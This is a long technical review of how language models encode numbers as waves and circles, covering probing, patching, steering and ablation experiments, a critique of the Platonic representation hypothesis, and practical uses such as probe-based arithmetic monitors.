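If the phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are equal in every neuron, the neurons together represent only the sum of the two points on the circle, as in the Pizza algorithm, whereas unrelated phases keep the two points separate. Across 703 trained networks, the phases were nearly always close to equal with both kinds of attention. The same was true of a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues published, in which two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group of neurons with the same frequency.

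This is good evidence that the two kinds of network start in the same way, and evidence against the claim that attention multiplies the inputs. The networks still differ, since the scores of Zhong and colleagues' two networks depended on $a-b$ to very different degrees. A network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding their embeddings, also kept the points separate. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same universal structure because a linear projection of the separate points gives their sum. That standard is loose, since the projection discards information, including everything that distinguishes one pair of opposite points from another.

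Even on the most favourable reading, these networks all represent numbers on circles but differ in the periods they use. When $p$ is prime, every frequency is equally good, because multiplying all the numbers by a constant turns one circle into another and preserves addition. Which frequencies a network uses depends largely on its random starting weights. In language models, periods are not equally good, because base 10 makes some more useful than others and the training text is full of round numbers.

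## Interventions that test whether models use the decoded numbers

A probe can recover a number that the model never uses. Suppose a hidden state encodes 437 along a direction that no later layer uses. The probe will still decode 437, but removing that information wouldn't change the model's answers. Some of the periodic patterns in number embeddings could also be unused, since they can arise because some numbers are more common in text than others.

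Researchers test what a model uses by changing its hidden states partway through a computation and checking whether the answer changes. In activation patching, they save a hidden state from one prompt and insert it at the same place while the model processes another. In steering, they add a multiple of a chosen direction $d$ to the hidden state $h$, giving $h+\alpha d$. In ablation, they remove a whole component, or only the part of $h$ that lies along certain directions.

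Patching in a whole hidden state can show that it contains information that affects the answer, but not which information. Steering along a direction can change the answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Ablation can show that the model needs the information that was removed, but performance may also drop because the altered hidden state is unlike any the later layers received in training.

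### Copies that the model ignores

Zhu and colleagues patched Mistral 7B as it added four-digit numbers. They changed the first number to 9999, saved the hidden states, and inserted them into a run with the original number. They measured the effect at each layer and position by

$$E=\frac{|o^*-o|}{|o'-o|}$$

where $o$ is the original answer, $o'$ is the answer with 9999, and $o^*$ is the answer after the patch.

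Probes can decode the first number at every later position in the prompt, but patching the words after that number had almost no effect, except at the last token. Patching had the largest effect at the positions of the digits before layer 14 and at the last token after layer 20. Zhu and colleagues concluded that at most positions the model stores the number without using it.

That goes a little too far, because the patch leaves the original digits in place and the model can still read the number there. The copies might matter if the original were missing. The measure is also insensitive to small digits, as their example of 5678 + 1234 shows.

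| Patched at layer 8 | Answer | $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6912 | 0 |
| First digit (5 → 9) | 10912 | 0.93 |
| Second digit (6 → 9) | 7212 | 0.07 |
| Third digit (7 → 9) | 6932 | 0.005 |
| Last digit (8 → 9) | 6913 | 0.0002 |
| All four digits | 11233 | 1 |

If a patch at another word changed only the last digit of the answer, it would also score about 0.0002, which looks like no effect.

The last digit in this example is a clearer case of unused information. Probes can read the whole value from the hidden state at the last digit of 9999, but when that state replaces the one for the 8, the model computes 5679 + 1234. It uses only the final 9 from this position and gets the other digits elsewhere.

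### Why a larger answer proves little

Zhu and colleagues also steered Mistral along the weights $w$ of the probe for the model's answer, using $d=w/\lVert w\rVert$ and $\alpha=2$. They counted a problem as a success if steering made the model's answer larger. Steering layers 14 to 19 together worked best, succeeding on 73% of 1,000 problems.

The probe also predicts how much larger the answer should be. Adding $\alpha d$ to one hidden state raises the probe's reading by $\alpha\lVert w\rVert$, and because the reading is a base-2 logarithm, the answer should grow by a factor of $2^{\alpha\lVert w\rVert}$. Counting larger answers doesn't test this, because about half would be larger even if steering merely replaced the answers with other plausible sums at random.

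Steering along the direction probably does influence the size of the answer, though it may also scramble the model's computation. For 2936 + 3519, steering layers 14 to 19 changed the answer from 6455 to 12515, while steering layers 0 to 5 produced gibberish. Reversing the direction gave smaller answers, with a similar pattern of success across layers. If steering only scrambled the computation, its effect wouldn't depend on the sign of the direction.

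The probe's direction $w$ doesn't seem to control the exact value. Zhu and colleagues added $\delta w/\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the hidden state, which raises the probe's reading by $\delta$, but the model still gave its original answer. They suggest that adding a vector in this way takes the hidden state out of its normal range, and that it may have to be rotated instead. This would make sense if the model represents exact values as positions on circles, where adding 1 means rotating a little around each circle.

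### Removing and replacing waves

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) was an early causal test of such circles. It filtered either the slow waves or the fast ones out of the outputs of the attention layers and multilayer perceptrons in a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on addition.

Removing the slow waves from the multilayer perceptrons cut accuracy to 35.9%, while removing the fast waves left it at 98.1%. In attention, removing the slow waves left accuracy at 99.1%, but removing the fast ones lowered it noticeably. The paper concludes that the perceptrons mainly approximate the size of the answer and that attention mainly handles remainders. General disruption is unlikely to explain the drops, because each filter lowered accuracy in one kind of component and barely affected it in the other.

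The results also show that ablating a component alone can hide its role. Removing slow waves from attention alone barely changed accuracy. But once they had been removed from the perceptrons, removing them from attention too reduced accuracy from 35.9% to 5.9%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied models without fine-tuning them, mainly GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. They gave the model a prompt such as 52 + 31 and replaced the hidden state at the first number's position with a reconstruction of the hidden state for another number, such as 47. This should change the answer to that of 47 + 31. The reconstruction came from their helix, whose line and four circles have only nine components in total. They measured how much the replacement raised the model's score for the new answer, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts.

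They compared the helix with the circles alone, the first nine principal component analysis (PCA) directions, and a nine-term polynomial. These are the results at the best layer for each.

| Task | Real hidden state | Helix | Circles only | Nine PCA directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
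| $a\times1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of $a$ after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix restores 86% of the effect of the real hidden state, and the circles alone restore 82%. The line therefore contributes little, although a probe can read it easily. Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested adding along a line fitted to GPT-J's number representations. The line fit with an $R^2$ of 0.997, but for sums below 100 this method gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself.

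Two controls support the result for addition. The helix still beat the PCA directions when the researchers fitted it to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest, and a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect. Ablating the helix directions from the hidden state hurt performance about as much as ablating the entire state. Ablating the nine PCA directions would be a useful comparison, because some of this damage could come from losing any directions in which the numbers vary strongly.

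The helix does less well on other tasks. To solve $x-a=0$, GPT-J only has to repeat $a$, yet the helix restores just 68% of the effect. On this task, the model must also use information about $a$ that the helix doesn't capture.

The measure has a weakness too, because it records only the score of the right answer. On a dial of period 10, a patch that raises the score of 78 also raises the scores of 68 and 88. GPT-J makes this kind of mistake even without a patch. When it answers an addition problem with a wrong number, the answer is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The model could therefore still give a wrong answer after a patch that greatly raises the right answer's score.

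Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model adds by rotating the two helices into a helix for the sum, as in the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last token. The multilayer perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later ones convert it into scores for the possible answers. At some layers, patching in the nine-component helix for the sum worked better than patching in 27 PCA directions. But the researchers couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix worked well for the input number but less well for the sum, and they think this model probably uses a modified algorithm.

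### Flipping one digit

Levy and Geva used a stricter criterion: whether the model wrote the intended number. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =", which it normally answers with the same number. At layer 3, they reversed the hidden state along the two directions of the dial for one digit. This moves the digit to the opposite mark, five places away, so flipping the tens digit should turn 375 into 325.

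| Flipped digit | Exactly the intended number | Close |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

A random number would be exactly right about 0.1% of the time, so these dials clearly affect the answer. A comparable intervention along a linear probe's direction succeeded in less than 1% of cases.

The "close" results are harder to judge. Levy and Geva count a result as close if it is nearer to the intended number than a result with the flipped digit off by one. For the units digit, only the exact number meets that definition, so the 50% must include errors of exactly one. If such errors count for every digit, a random number would be close about 19% of the time for the hundreds digit, 2% for the tens and 0.3% for the units, which makes the 50% for the units digit far more impressive than the 47% for the hundreds.

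To get these results, the researchers had to make the reversed dial 19 times as strong as the original. They chose the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They reason that the model may represent the number in several ways, and that a stronger signal gives the dial more weight among them. But with this scaling, the experiment doesn't show how much the dial matters at its normal strength. The linear intervention may not have had the same advantage, since the researchers describe the scaling only for the dials.

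The experiment also can't show that the model has a separate dial for each digit. A half turn of a tens-digit dial changes 375 into 325, but so does a half turn on a circle of period 100, which adds 50 and wraps around at 100. An 18° turn would distinguish the two, because it would change 375 to 380 on the period-100 circle but leave the tens digit halfway between 7 and 8 on a digit dial.

Levy and Geva support their digit account with the model's ordinary mistakes. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its errors were in a single digit of the answer, often not the last. This fits a model that works with digits or remainders rather than a single magnitude, but it doesn't show where the errors arise. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J's errors of 10 come from failed carries and found no sign that they do. They attribute the errors to the final stage, where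 the model converts the sum into scores.

### Repairing four embeddings

Kadlčík and colleagues tried to improve Llama 3 1B's arithmetic by changing its input embeddings. Their sinusoidal probe had decoded four numbers incorrectly (0, 4, 977 and 999). They kept the probe fixed and used gradient descent to adjust the embeddings of those numbers so that the probe would decode them correctly. On problems in which one of the four numbers was an input or the answer, the model's error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% in addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% in multiplication.

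Ordinary gradient descent can move an embedding only along the 100 directions that the probe reads, so the improvement at addition is evidence that the model's arithmetic depends on something in those directions. Moving the embeddings equally far in random directions would test whether the wave pattern itself is responsible. Some of the improvement could also come from the output side, because if the model uses the same vectors to score possible answers, the repair also changes how likely it is to write 0 or 4. Kadlčík and colleagues describe the scale of the experiment as anecdotal.

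They also found that misread numbers occur in many ordinary errors, including 39% of OLMo 2 1B's addition errors. Such shares mean little without a base rate. If a probe misread a fifth of all numbers, 36% of random pairs would contain at least one misread number, even if misreading were unrelated to the model's errors.

Llama 3 1B makes unusually many errors when adding 4, but the misread numbers don't make subtraction any harder. The addition test used numbers from 1 to 499, so 4 is the only misread number in it. It occurs in 0.4% of the pairs but 4.6% of the errors. The subtraction test used numbers up to 999, so it also includes 977 and 999. Together, the three misread numbers occur in 0.6% of its pairs and 0.4% of its errors.

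### Steering towards the right answer

Štefánik and colleagues used their probes to correct wrong answers. They constructed a vector that the probe decodes as the correct result and pushed the model's hidden state towards it. With the best strength of push for each layer, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors.

This test is much harder than getting the model to produce a larger answer, because the model has to write one particular number. The result shows that later layers can use at least part of the encoding that the probe has learned. But the researchers had to supply the correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had already computed it. They also chose the best strength for each layer, which makes the percentages look somewhat better than they would with a strength fixed in advance.

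The model may also have been close to the right answer already, in which case a small change would be enough to correct it. Steering towards a chosen wrong number, such as the correct answer plus 7, would control for this. If that worked as often, the wave code would be a general way to set the model's answer.

### Right answers inside wrong ones

Štefánik and colleagues make the bolder claim that Llama 3.2 3B often reaches the correct result internally and then loses it. By their count, this happened in 56.8% of its errors in subtraction, 26.3% in multiplication and 94.4% in division. The model answered only 5.9% of the division problems correctly, so if that count is right, it had the correct answer at some point in nearly all of them.

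The count includes every error for which the probe reads the correct answer at any layer, so with 28 layers the probe has up to 28 chances per problem. Small quotients are also common in division, so guessing could succeed often. The success rate of guessing depends on which problems one chooses, as the following calculation for numbers up to 999 shows.

| Division problems | Always guessing the most common quotient | 28 different guesses |
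|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, first number not smaller, rounded down | 50% | 97% |
| Only pairs that divide exactly | 14% | 55% |
| Every quotient from 1 to 999 equally common | 0.1% | 2.8% |

The last column is an upper limit on how often guessing would succeed. Neighbouring layers usually give similar readings, so the probe wouldn't make 28 different guesses. Still, 94.4% could mean very little for the first kind of problem and a great deal for the third. A fair baseline would be a probe trained on the same quotients in shuffled order and also given credit for a hit at any layer.

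Even a probe that beats this baseline might be doing the division itself. Suppose the hidden state contains the logarithms of both operands, each along its own direction. A linear probe can subtract one from the other to get the logarithm of the quotient. For 912 ÷ 304, it would get 9.83 − 8.25 = 1.58, the base-2 logarithm of 3. An estimate of the quotient that was off by 10% would still round to 3, so the probe could find small quotients even if the model never divided. For a quotient of 100, the estimate would have to be accurate to about 0.5%, so an exact reading would be better evidence that the model had computed it.

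A linear probe can't do the same for the last digit of a sum. Suppose the hidden state is just a part that depends on $a$ plus a part that depends on $b$. A linear probe's score for "the sum is even" is then $u(a)+v(b)$ for some functions $u$ and $v$. This score should be positive for 2 + 4 and 3 + 5, and negative for 2 + 5 and 3 + 4. But the first two scores add up to

$$u(2)+v(4)+u(3)+v(5)$$

and so do the last two. The same total can't be both positive and negative. If a linear probe reliably reads the exact sum, the model must already have combined the two numbers. The near-perfect decoding that Štefánik and colleagues report for addition is therefore much better evidence of an internal result than their figure for division.

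They also tested the claim by removing layers, since the model should do better without a layer that destroys correct results. They looked for layers where the probe could no longer read a correct result it had read one layer earlier, and removed the worst three one at a time. In multiplication, only one of the three removals helped, raising accuracy from 90.38% to 92.91%. In division, all three helped, reducing errors by 27% to 64%.

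These gains are real, but the explanation is doubtful. The three layers for division were 5, 9 and 11, and Štefánik and colleagues acknowledge that probes find a negligible number of correct results in the lower layers. Protecting so few results can't eliminate up to 64% of the errors. In Mistral and GPT-J, the operands' values mostly reach the last token in later layers. If the same is true of Llama, a correct quotient found at the last token before layer 5 is more likely to have been decoded by chance than to be a result the model computed.

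If the model answered only 5.9% of the same problems correctly before the removal, its accuracy must have risen to between 31% and 66%. Such a large jump from deleting one early layer suggests that the intact model was failing for some other reason, such as writing its answers in an unexpected format. Removing early layers that the probes don't implicate would show whether the choice of layer matters.

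## What representational convergence would imply

If separately trained models arrange numbers in the same way, the arrangement may reflect the same facts about numbers, or only the same kind of training text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for the first sort of explanation. The hypothesis concerns representations in general, so numbers can test only a small part of it.

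### Why models might converge

The Platonic representation hypothesis is that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. In the hypothesis, images and text are the shadows, and the events behind them are the world.

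Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. The first is training on many tasks. Each task rules out some representations, so fewer representations suit a thousand tasks than ten, and predicting the next word of any text amounts to a great many tasks. The second is capacity. If a best representation exists, two small models may be unable to express it and may learn different substitutes, while two large ones can both learn it. But capacity alone wouldn't make representations converge, because a large model could also fit its data in many complicated ways. The third cause is a bias towards simplicity. Networks tend to find simple fits, and Huh and colleagues assume that this tendency grows with size.

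As evidence, the researchers compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. They also found that better language models more closely matched vision models in which captioned images they represented as similar.

To define the shared model, they describe an idealised world made up of discrete events. Each observation, whether a picture or a word, corresponds to exactly one event, and each event to one observation of each kind. A model $f$ learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the best solution satisfies

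$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b)=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c$$

where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur within some window of time, and $c$ is a constant. This is the same measure of co-occurrence from which Karkada and colleagues derived circles for the months. Because observations and events match one to one, the probabilities are the same for pictures, for words and for the events themselves. Two such models therefore end up with the same dot products, up to a constant, even if one has seen only pictures and the other only words.

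*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but objects that a statistical model of reality isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. Most of this objection can be met by rewording the convergence hypothesis to say that models could converge to a set of dot products that encodes the statistics of reality. But those statistics don't determine a single set, because the probabilities depend on the length of the window, which is a feature of the learner and not of the world.

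### From number embeddings to reality

An argument from number embeddings to a shared model of reality needs four premises:

1. The similarity between models exceeds chance.
2. Its source is the world, rather than shared text, tokenizers or base-10 notation.
3. What holds for numbers holds for other concepts.
4. Models with similar geometry have similar content or perform similar computations.

The safest premise is that the agreement between Llama 3 and OLMo 2 is not due to chance, because shuffling the numbers in one model would bring the average similarity score down to zero.

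The agreement between language models and vision models is also above chance but small. The nearest-neighbour score that Huh and colleagues report reaches only 0.16 out of a possible 1. At that score, a language model and a vision model share on average 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, where chance would give about 0.1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

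Gröger and colleagues corrected such scores for chance and proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge only on which items are neighbours. They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. Models with the same overall geometry must agree on neighbours, but the converse does not hold.

### World or notation

In the idealised world, notation shouldn't matter, because writing 437 as 1E2, its form in base 15, renames the event without changing any probability. Yet in Fu and colleagues' addition experiments, the base determined which remainders the models learned. In the idealised argument, each number is one indivisible observation, but these models received long numbers in pieces that depended on the base.

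Even when a number is a single token, the base people use affects how often they write it, and those frequencies are enough to produce Fourier spikes. We treat 400 as a round number, but in base 15 it would be written 1BA, and presumably nobody would round to it.

Notation affects which facts about a number a model encodes, but not whether those facts are true. In every notation, 437 is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5.

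Remainders after division by 3 are a better candidate for structure that doesn't come from base 10. Probes read them almost perfectly in Llama 3 8B and not at all in the smaller GPT-2 XL. This fits the idea that larger models converge, but the two models also differ in their training data. The structure could again come from the text, because numbers related to dozens, hours and minutes are often multiples of 3.

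Fu and colleagues compare the similarity between models' representations to convergent evolution, in which unrelated animals develop similar traits under similar pressures. Vertebrates and cephalopods, for example, evolved similar eyes independently, and light behaves the same way for both. For number embeddings, however, the researchers identify training data and tokenization as the shared pressures. So the comparison explains why the representations are similar, but it does not support the claim that the models have converged on a representation of reality.

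For some other concepts, the structure more plausibly comes from the world. In Karkada and colleagues' account, the circle of months is robust because many other words also depend on the season. Seasons exist whether or not anyone writes about them. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry and uses it to explain why language models arrange celestial objects on a sphere. The immediate cause is still the statistics of text, but the text probably has this symmetry because the sky has it.

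A number's size may resemble these cases more than its last digit does. Things that come in quantities of about 400 differ from things that come in quantities of about 4, however the numbers are written. The rough magnitude that regression probes recover therefore more plausibly reflects the world than the period-10 wave does.

A good test of convergence would compare models whose data don't share a notation. Huh and colleagues did something similar for colours. They computed one layout of colours from how often colours occur together in images and another from language models, and both roughly matched the layout of human colour perception. A test for numbers could compare a language model's vectors for numerals with a vision model's vectors for pictures of that many dots. The two might agree on magnitude but not on digits, because a picture of 437 dots doesn't show the digits of 437. An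 easier test would use models trained mainly on Chinese or Japanese, which Štefánik and colleagues list as untested. Number systems in these languages often group digits in units of 10,000, although the base is still 10.

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that models also converge when they share no text. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated sentences in two artificial languages by expanding an abstract symbol through four levels of rules. The languages had the same upper rules, which stand for meaning, but different lower rules and symbols, which stand for wording. Transformers trained on only one language each still developed similar middle layers, in that a sentence and its translation had similar neighbours. The first and last layers, which handle the wording, were less alike. The similarity also weakened when the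 languages shared fewer levels of rules.

This shows that models don't need a shared vocabulary to become similar. It can't show that natural text has a common hidden source, because the researchers built one into their data. But their theory also predicts that, if each layer of a real model adds more abstract information to what it receives, removing the part of a layer's representations that a linear map can predict from the previous layer should make the representations of translations more similar. It did so in most layers of Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B, for English paired with Romanian and with Polish. This result makes a shared hierarchy behind different languages more plausible. For numbers, though, the shared source could be decimal notation, which English, Romanian and Polish texts all use.

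### Whether numbers are typical

Štefánik and colleagues call number representations exceptional, and their comparison with random word pieces supports this. Anyone who treated numbers as typical would therefore overestimate how similar models are in general.

Their evidence on other ordered sequences comes from very little data. In all six models, their new sinusoidal probe had only six weekdays or eleven months to learn from, yet it missed only the first weekday and the first month. A random guesser would get at least 6 of 7 weekdays right about once in 19,000 attempts.

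The probe's formula may explain why it misses the first item, which is numbered zero. When $n=0$, the wave $a_j\sin(f_jn+\varphi_j)$ reduces to $a_j\sin\varphi_j$, so if the fitted phases stay near zero, that item's score stays near zero regardless of the vector.

But random guessing is too easy a baseline. The probe has far more weights than examples, and the researchers report its best held-out accuracy, which favours configurations that did well by chance. They could repeat the test with the days in the wrong order. There are only 360 ways to arrange seven days in a ring, ignoring rotations and reflections, so they could try them all.

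The number words "one" to "ten" were harder to identify than numerals. In five of the models, the new probe identified 5, 6, 6, 8 and 8 of the ten words, and the older probe only 3 or 4. The probe for number words had nine training examples, whereas the probes for numerals had hundreds, which may explain some of the difference. The wave pattern may also be tied to numerals more than to the values they share with the words. Training a probe on just nine of the numerals 1 to 10 would show how much of the difference comes from the lack of data.

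Even perfect scores would support only the weakest sense of "universal", because each model had its own probe. They would also give little evidence about how models represent concepts that have no natural order, such as "dog" or "freedom".

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an account that covers unordered concepts as well. They describe a model's vector for an item $X$ as

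$$f(X)=A\,(Z\odot M)+\eta$$

Here $Z$ is a list of zeros and ones recording which attributes the item has, and $M$ lists the weight the model gives each attribute. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The matrix $A$ has one direction per attribute, and $\eta$ is noise from limited training data. Only $Z$ is the same for all models. Items that share enough attributes will be neighbours in any good model, but exact distances depend on $A$ and $M$, which can differ between models. This would explain why models agree more on neighbours than on distances.

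The researchers tested the account on 30 representations from language models, text-embedding models, image models and models trained on both images and text. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These features were usually more similar across models than the original vectors were, especially between images and text. In a separate test of language models and text-embedding models, representations of common English words were more similar across models than those of rare words. This was also true when the researchers used only single-token words or words of one part of speech. The largest models had 4 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's much larger ones.

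If frequency matters for numbers too, models should agree more about common round numbers than about rarer numbers like 437. Frequency may also explain part of the advantage that number tokens had over random word pieces, because Štefánik and colleagues didn't match the two groups by frequency.

Circles are harder to fit into this account, which assumes that the directions of different attributes are nearly orthogonal. If the attributes of 437 are its three digits, then 431 and 438 should be equally close to it, since each shares two digits with it. On a circle of period 10, 438 is much closer. Bangachev and colleagues make a good case that many models share some structure, but it may not be the structure that the number probes detect.

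### Similar geometry, different computation

Two models can represent numbers on the same circles and still compute with them differently, as Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B do. Similar circles in two models are therefore a reason to look for a shared algorithm, but they are not evidence that one exists.

Similar geometry doesn't guarantee that one probe can serve two languages, even within a single model. Doshi and colleagues trained a transformer on two artificial languages, then trained a linear probe on sentences in one of them to recover a symbol from their shared rules. The probe worked on the other language only if the transformer's training data had included sentences that mixed the two. When mixing was half as common, the transformer needed about twice as much data. Without any mixing, extra data didn't help, even though the two languages had similar geometry.

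Different notations for numbers may behave like these languages, which would fit the poor probe transfer between ordinary and scientific notation reported in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*. If so, probes should transfer best between notations that writers often mix in the same passage, which researchers could test by measuring how often each pair of notations occurs together in training text.

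### What the vectors are about

A philosophical objection applies even if the similarity is perfect and the computations match. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similarity between models can't establish what their internal states represent. They rely on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and sometimes when they see a horse in bad light. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "dog or horse in bad light", and the person is never mistaken. A theory of representation has to explain why the state represents dogs, rather than the light they reflect, and why it is an error when a horse causes it.

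The corresponding question for numbers is whether the hidden state for "437" represents the number, the numeral or the token. All three occur together, so a hidden state that correlates with one correlates with all of them. Comparing two models doesn't answer the question, because both could represent the numeral.

Perfect circles are a more extreme example, because moving every number one place along them leaves the similarity table unchanged. Two models can therefore have an RSA of exactly 1 even if the vector that represents 438 in one represents 437 in the other. To tell which number a vector represents, one has to know which inputs produce it or what later layers do with it, and the table contains neither.

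One reply to the objection is to adopt a more modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, which Landau and Keren acknowledge. On this reading, models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data, which leaves open whether reality has a single underlying structure. Landau and Keren argue that Huh and colleagues invite the stronger reading by comparing their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories get closer and closer to the truth. The modest reading avoids most of the objection but gives up the most striking part of the hypothesis.

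A second reply is that a state's function determines what it represents. In these teleosemantic theories, a state represents dogs if its function is to help the animal respond to dogs, so if it responds to a horse, it has malfunctioned. Classical versions derive that function from an evolutionary history, which language models lack. The philosopher Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person created when lightning strikes a swamp, raises the same difficulty because he has no history to give his states a function. Nicholas Shea answers that Swampman's states could acquire content as he learns from feedback and settles into successful patterns of behaviour. Training could likewise give content to a language model's internal states, since it preserves those that help the model predict correctly.

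If function is what matters, intervention experiments are more relevant than similarity scores. Landau and Keren ask researchers to identify the states that carry content, show how those states contribute to success and failure, and trace their effects through the model. Researchers have begun to do this for numbers. For example, Levy and Geva reversed digits' dials, and their results are evidence that later layers use a digit's dial as information about the number.

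These experiments still don't show whether a model represents numbers or only numerals. A model that adds by manipulating digits, as children do on paper, would respond to the reversed dial in the same way as one that represents quantities. The evidence would be stronger if the same intervention had the corresponding effect on "437", "four hundred and thirty-seven" and 4.37 × 10², because a state that plays the same role for all three more plausibly represents the number itself.

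Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues as technical support, but this part of their argument is weaker. They take the result to be that larger models have more chance correlations between activations and target properties. Gröger and colleagues actually show that scores comparing two models rise with width and depth. That result bears on whether the models are similar at all, but the objection about content doesn't depend on it, as the example of the shifted circles shows.

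### Practical uses

Most practical uses of number probes don't depend on models sharing a picture of reality. Some don't even require different models to be alike.

**Reusing interpretability tools.** If the same kind of probe works on many models, researchers can reuse its design and train it afresh on each model. The evidence for such a shared form is good among models with number tokens. Reusing the trained probe itself would require a probe that works across models, and nobody seems to have tested one for numeric values. The benefit for numbers would be small anyway, because researchers can read the correct label directly from text such as "437", and fitting an alignment map between models also takes work. A cross-model probe would be more valuable for properties that are hard to label, such as whether a model's statement is true.

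A monitor could check a model's arithmetic by using a probe to read the internal result and raising an alarm if it differs from the written answer. This requires a reliable probe only for the model being checked, so it doesn't depend on convergence between models. A probe that works across layers would help, because the monitor could use it throughout the middle layers.

Figures from Štefánik and colleagues for Llama 3.2 3B suggest how well such a monitor might work if it raised an alarm whenever no layer's probe found the number the model wrote.

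| Operation | Wrong answers, share of all problems | Correct answers that no probe finds, share of all problems | Highest possible share of alarms that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 0.2% | 0.03% | 87% |
| Multiplication | 9.6% | 23.6% | 29% |

The last column assumes that the monitor catches every error, which is optimistic because the probe may read the same wrong number that the model writes. Even then, at least seven in ten alarms in multiplication would be false. A monitor could try to correct the model using the probe's reading, but different layers may give different numbers, with no way to tell which is right. For a sum stated in the prompt, a calculator is simpler and exact. Internal monitoring would be more useful when a model calculates something without writing out the problem.

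**Designing number embeddings.** Engineers can give a model wave-based number embeddings instead of waiting for it to learn them. Fu and colleagues note that building in such features, as FoNE does, helps models learn arithmetic. The design only has to work in the model that uses it, so it doesn't require universality in any sense, and relying on base 10 is an advantage when people write their numbers in base 10. Many models develop similar waves by themselves, which is a reason to try the design. But OLMo 2 32B adds accurately without a clear wave pattern in its embeddings, so other designs might work as well.
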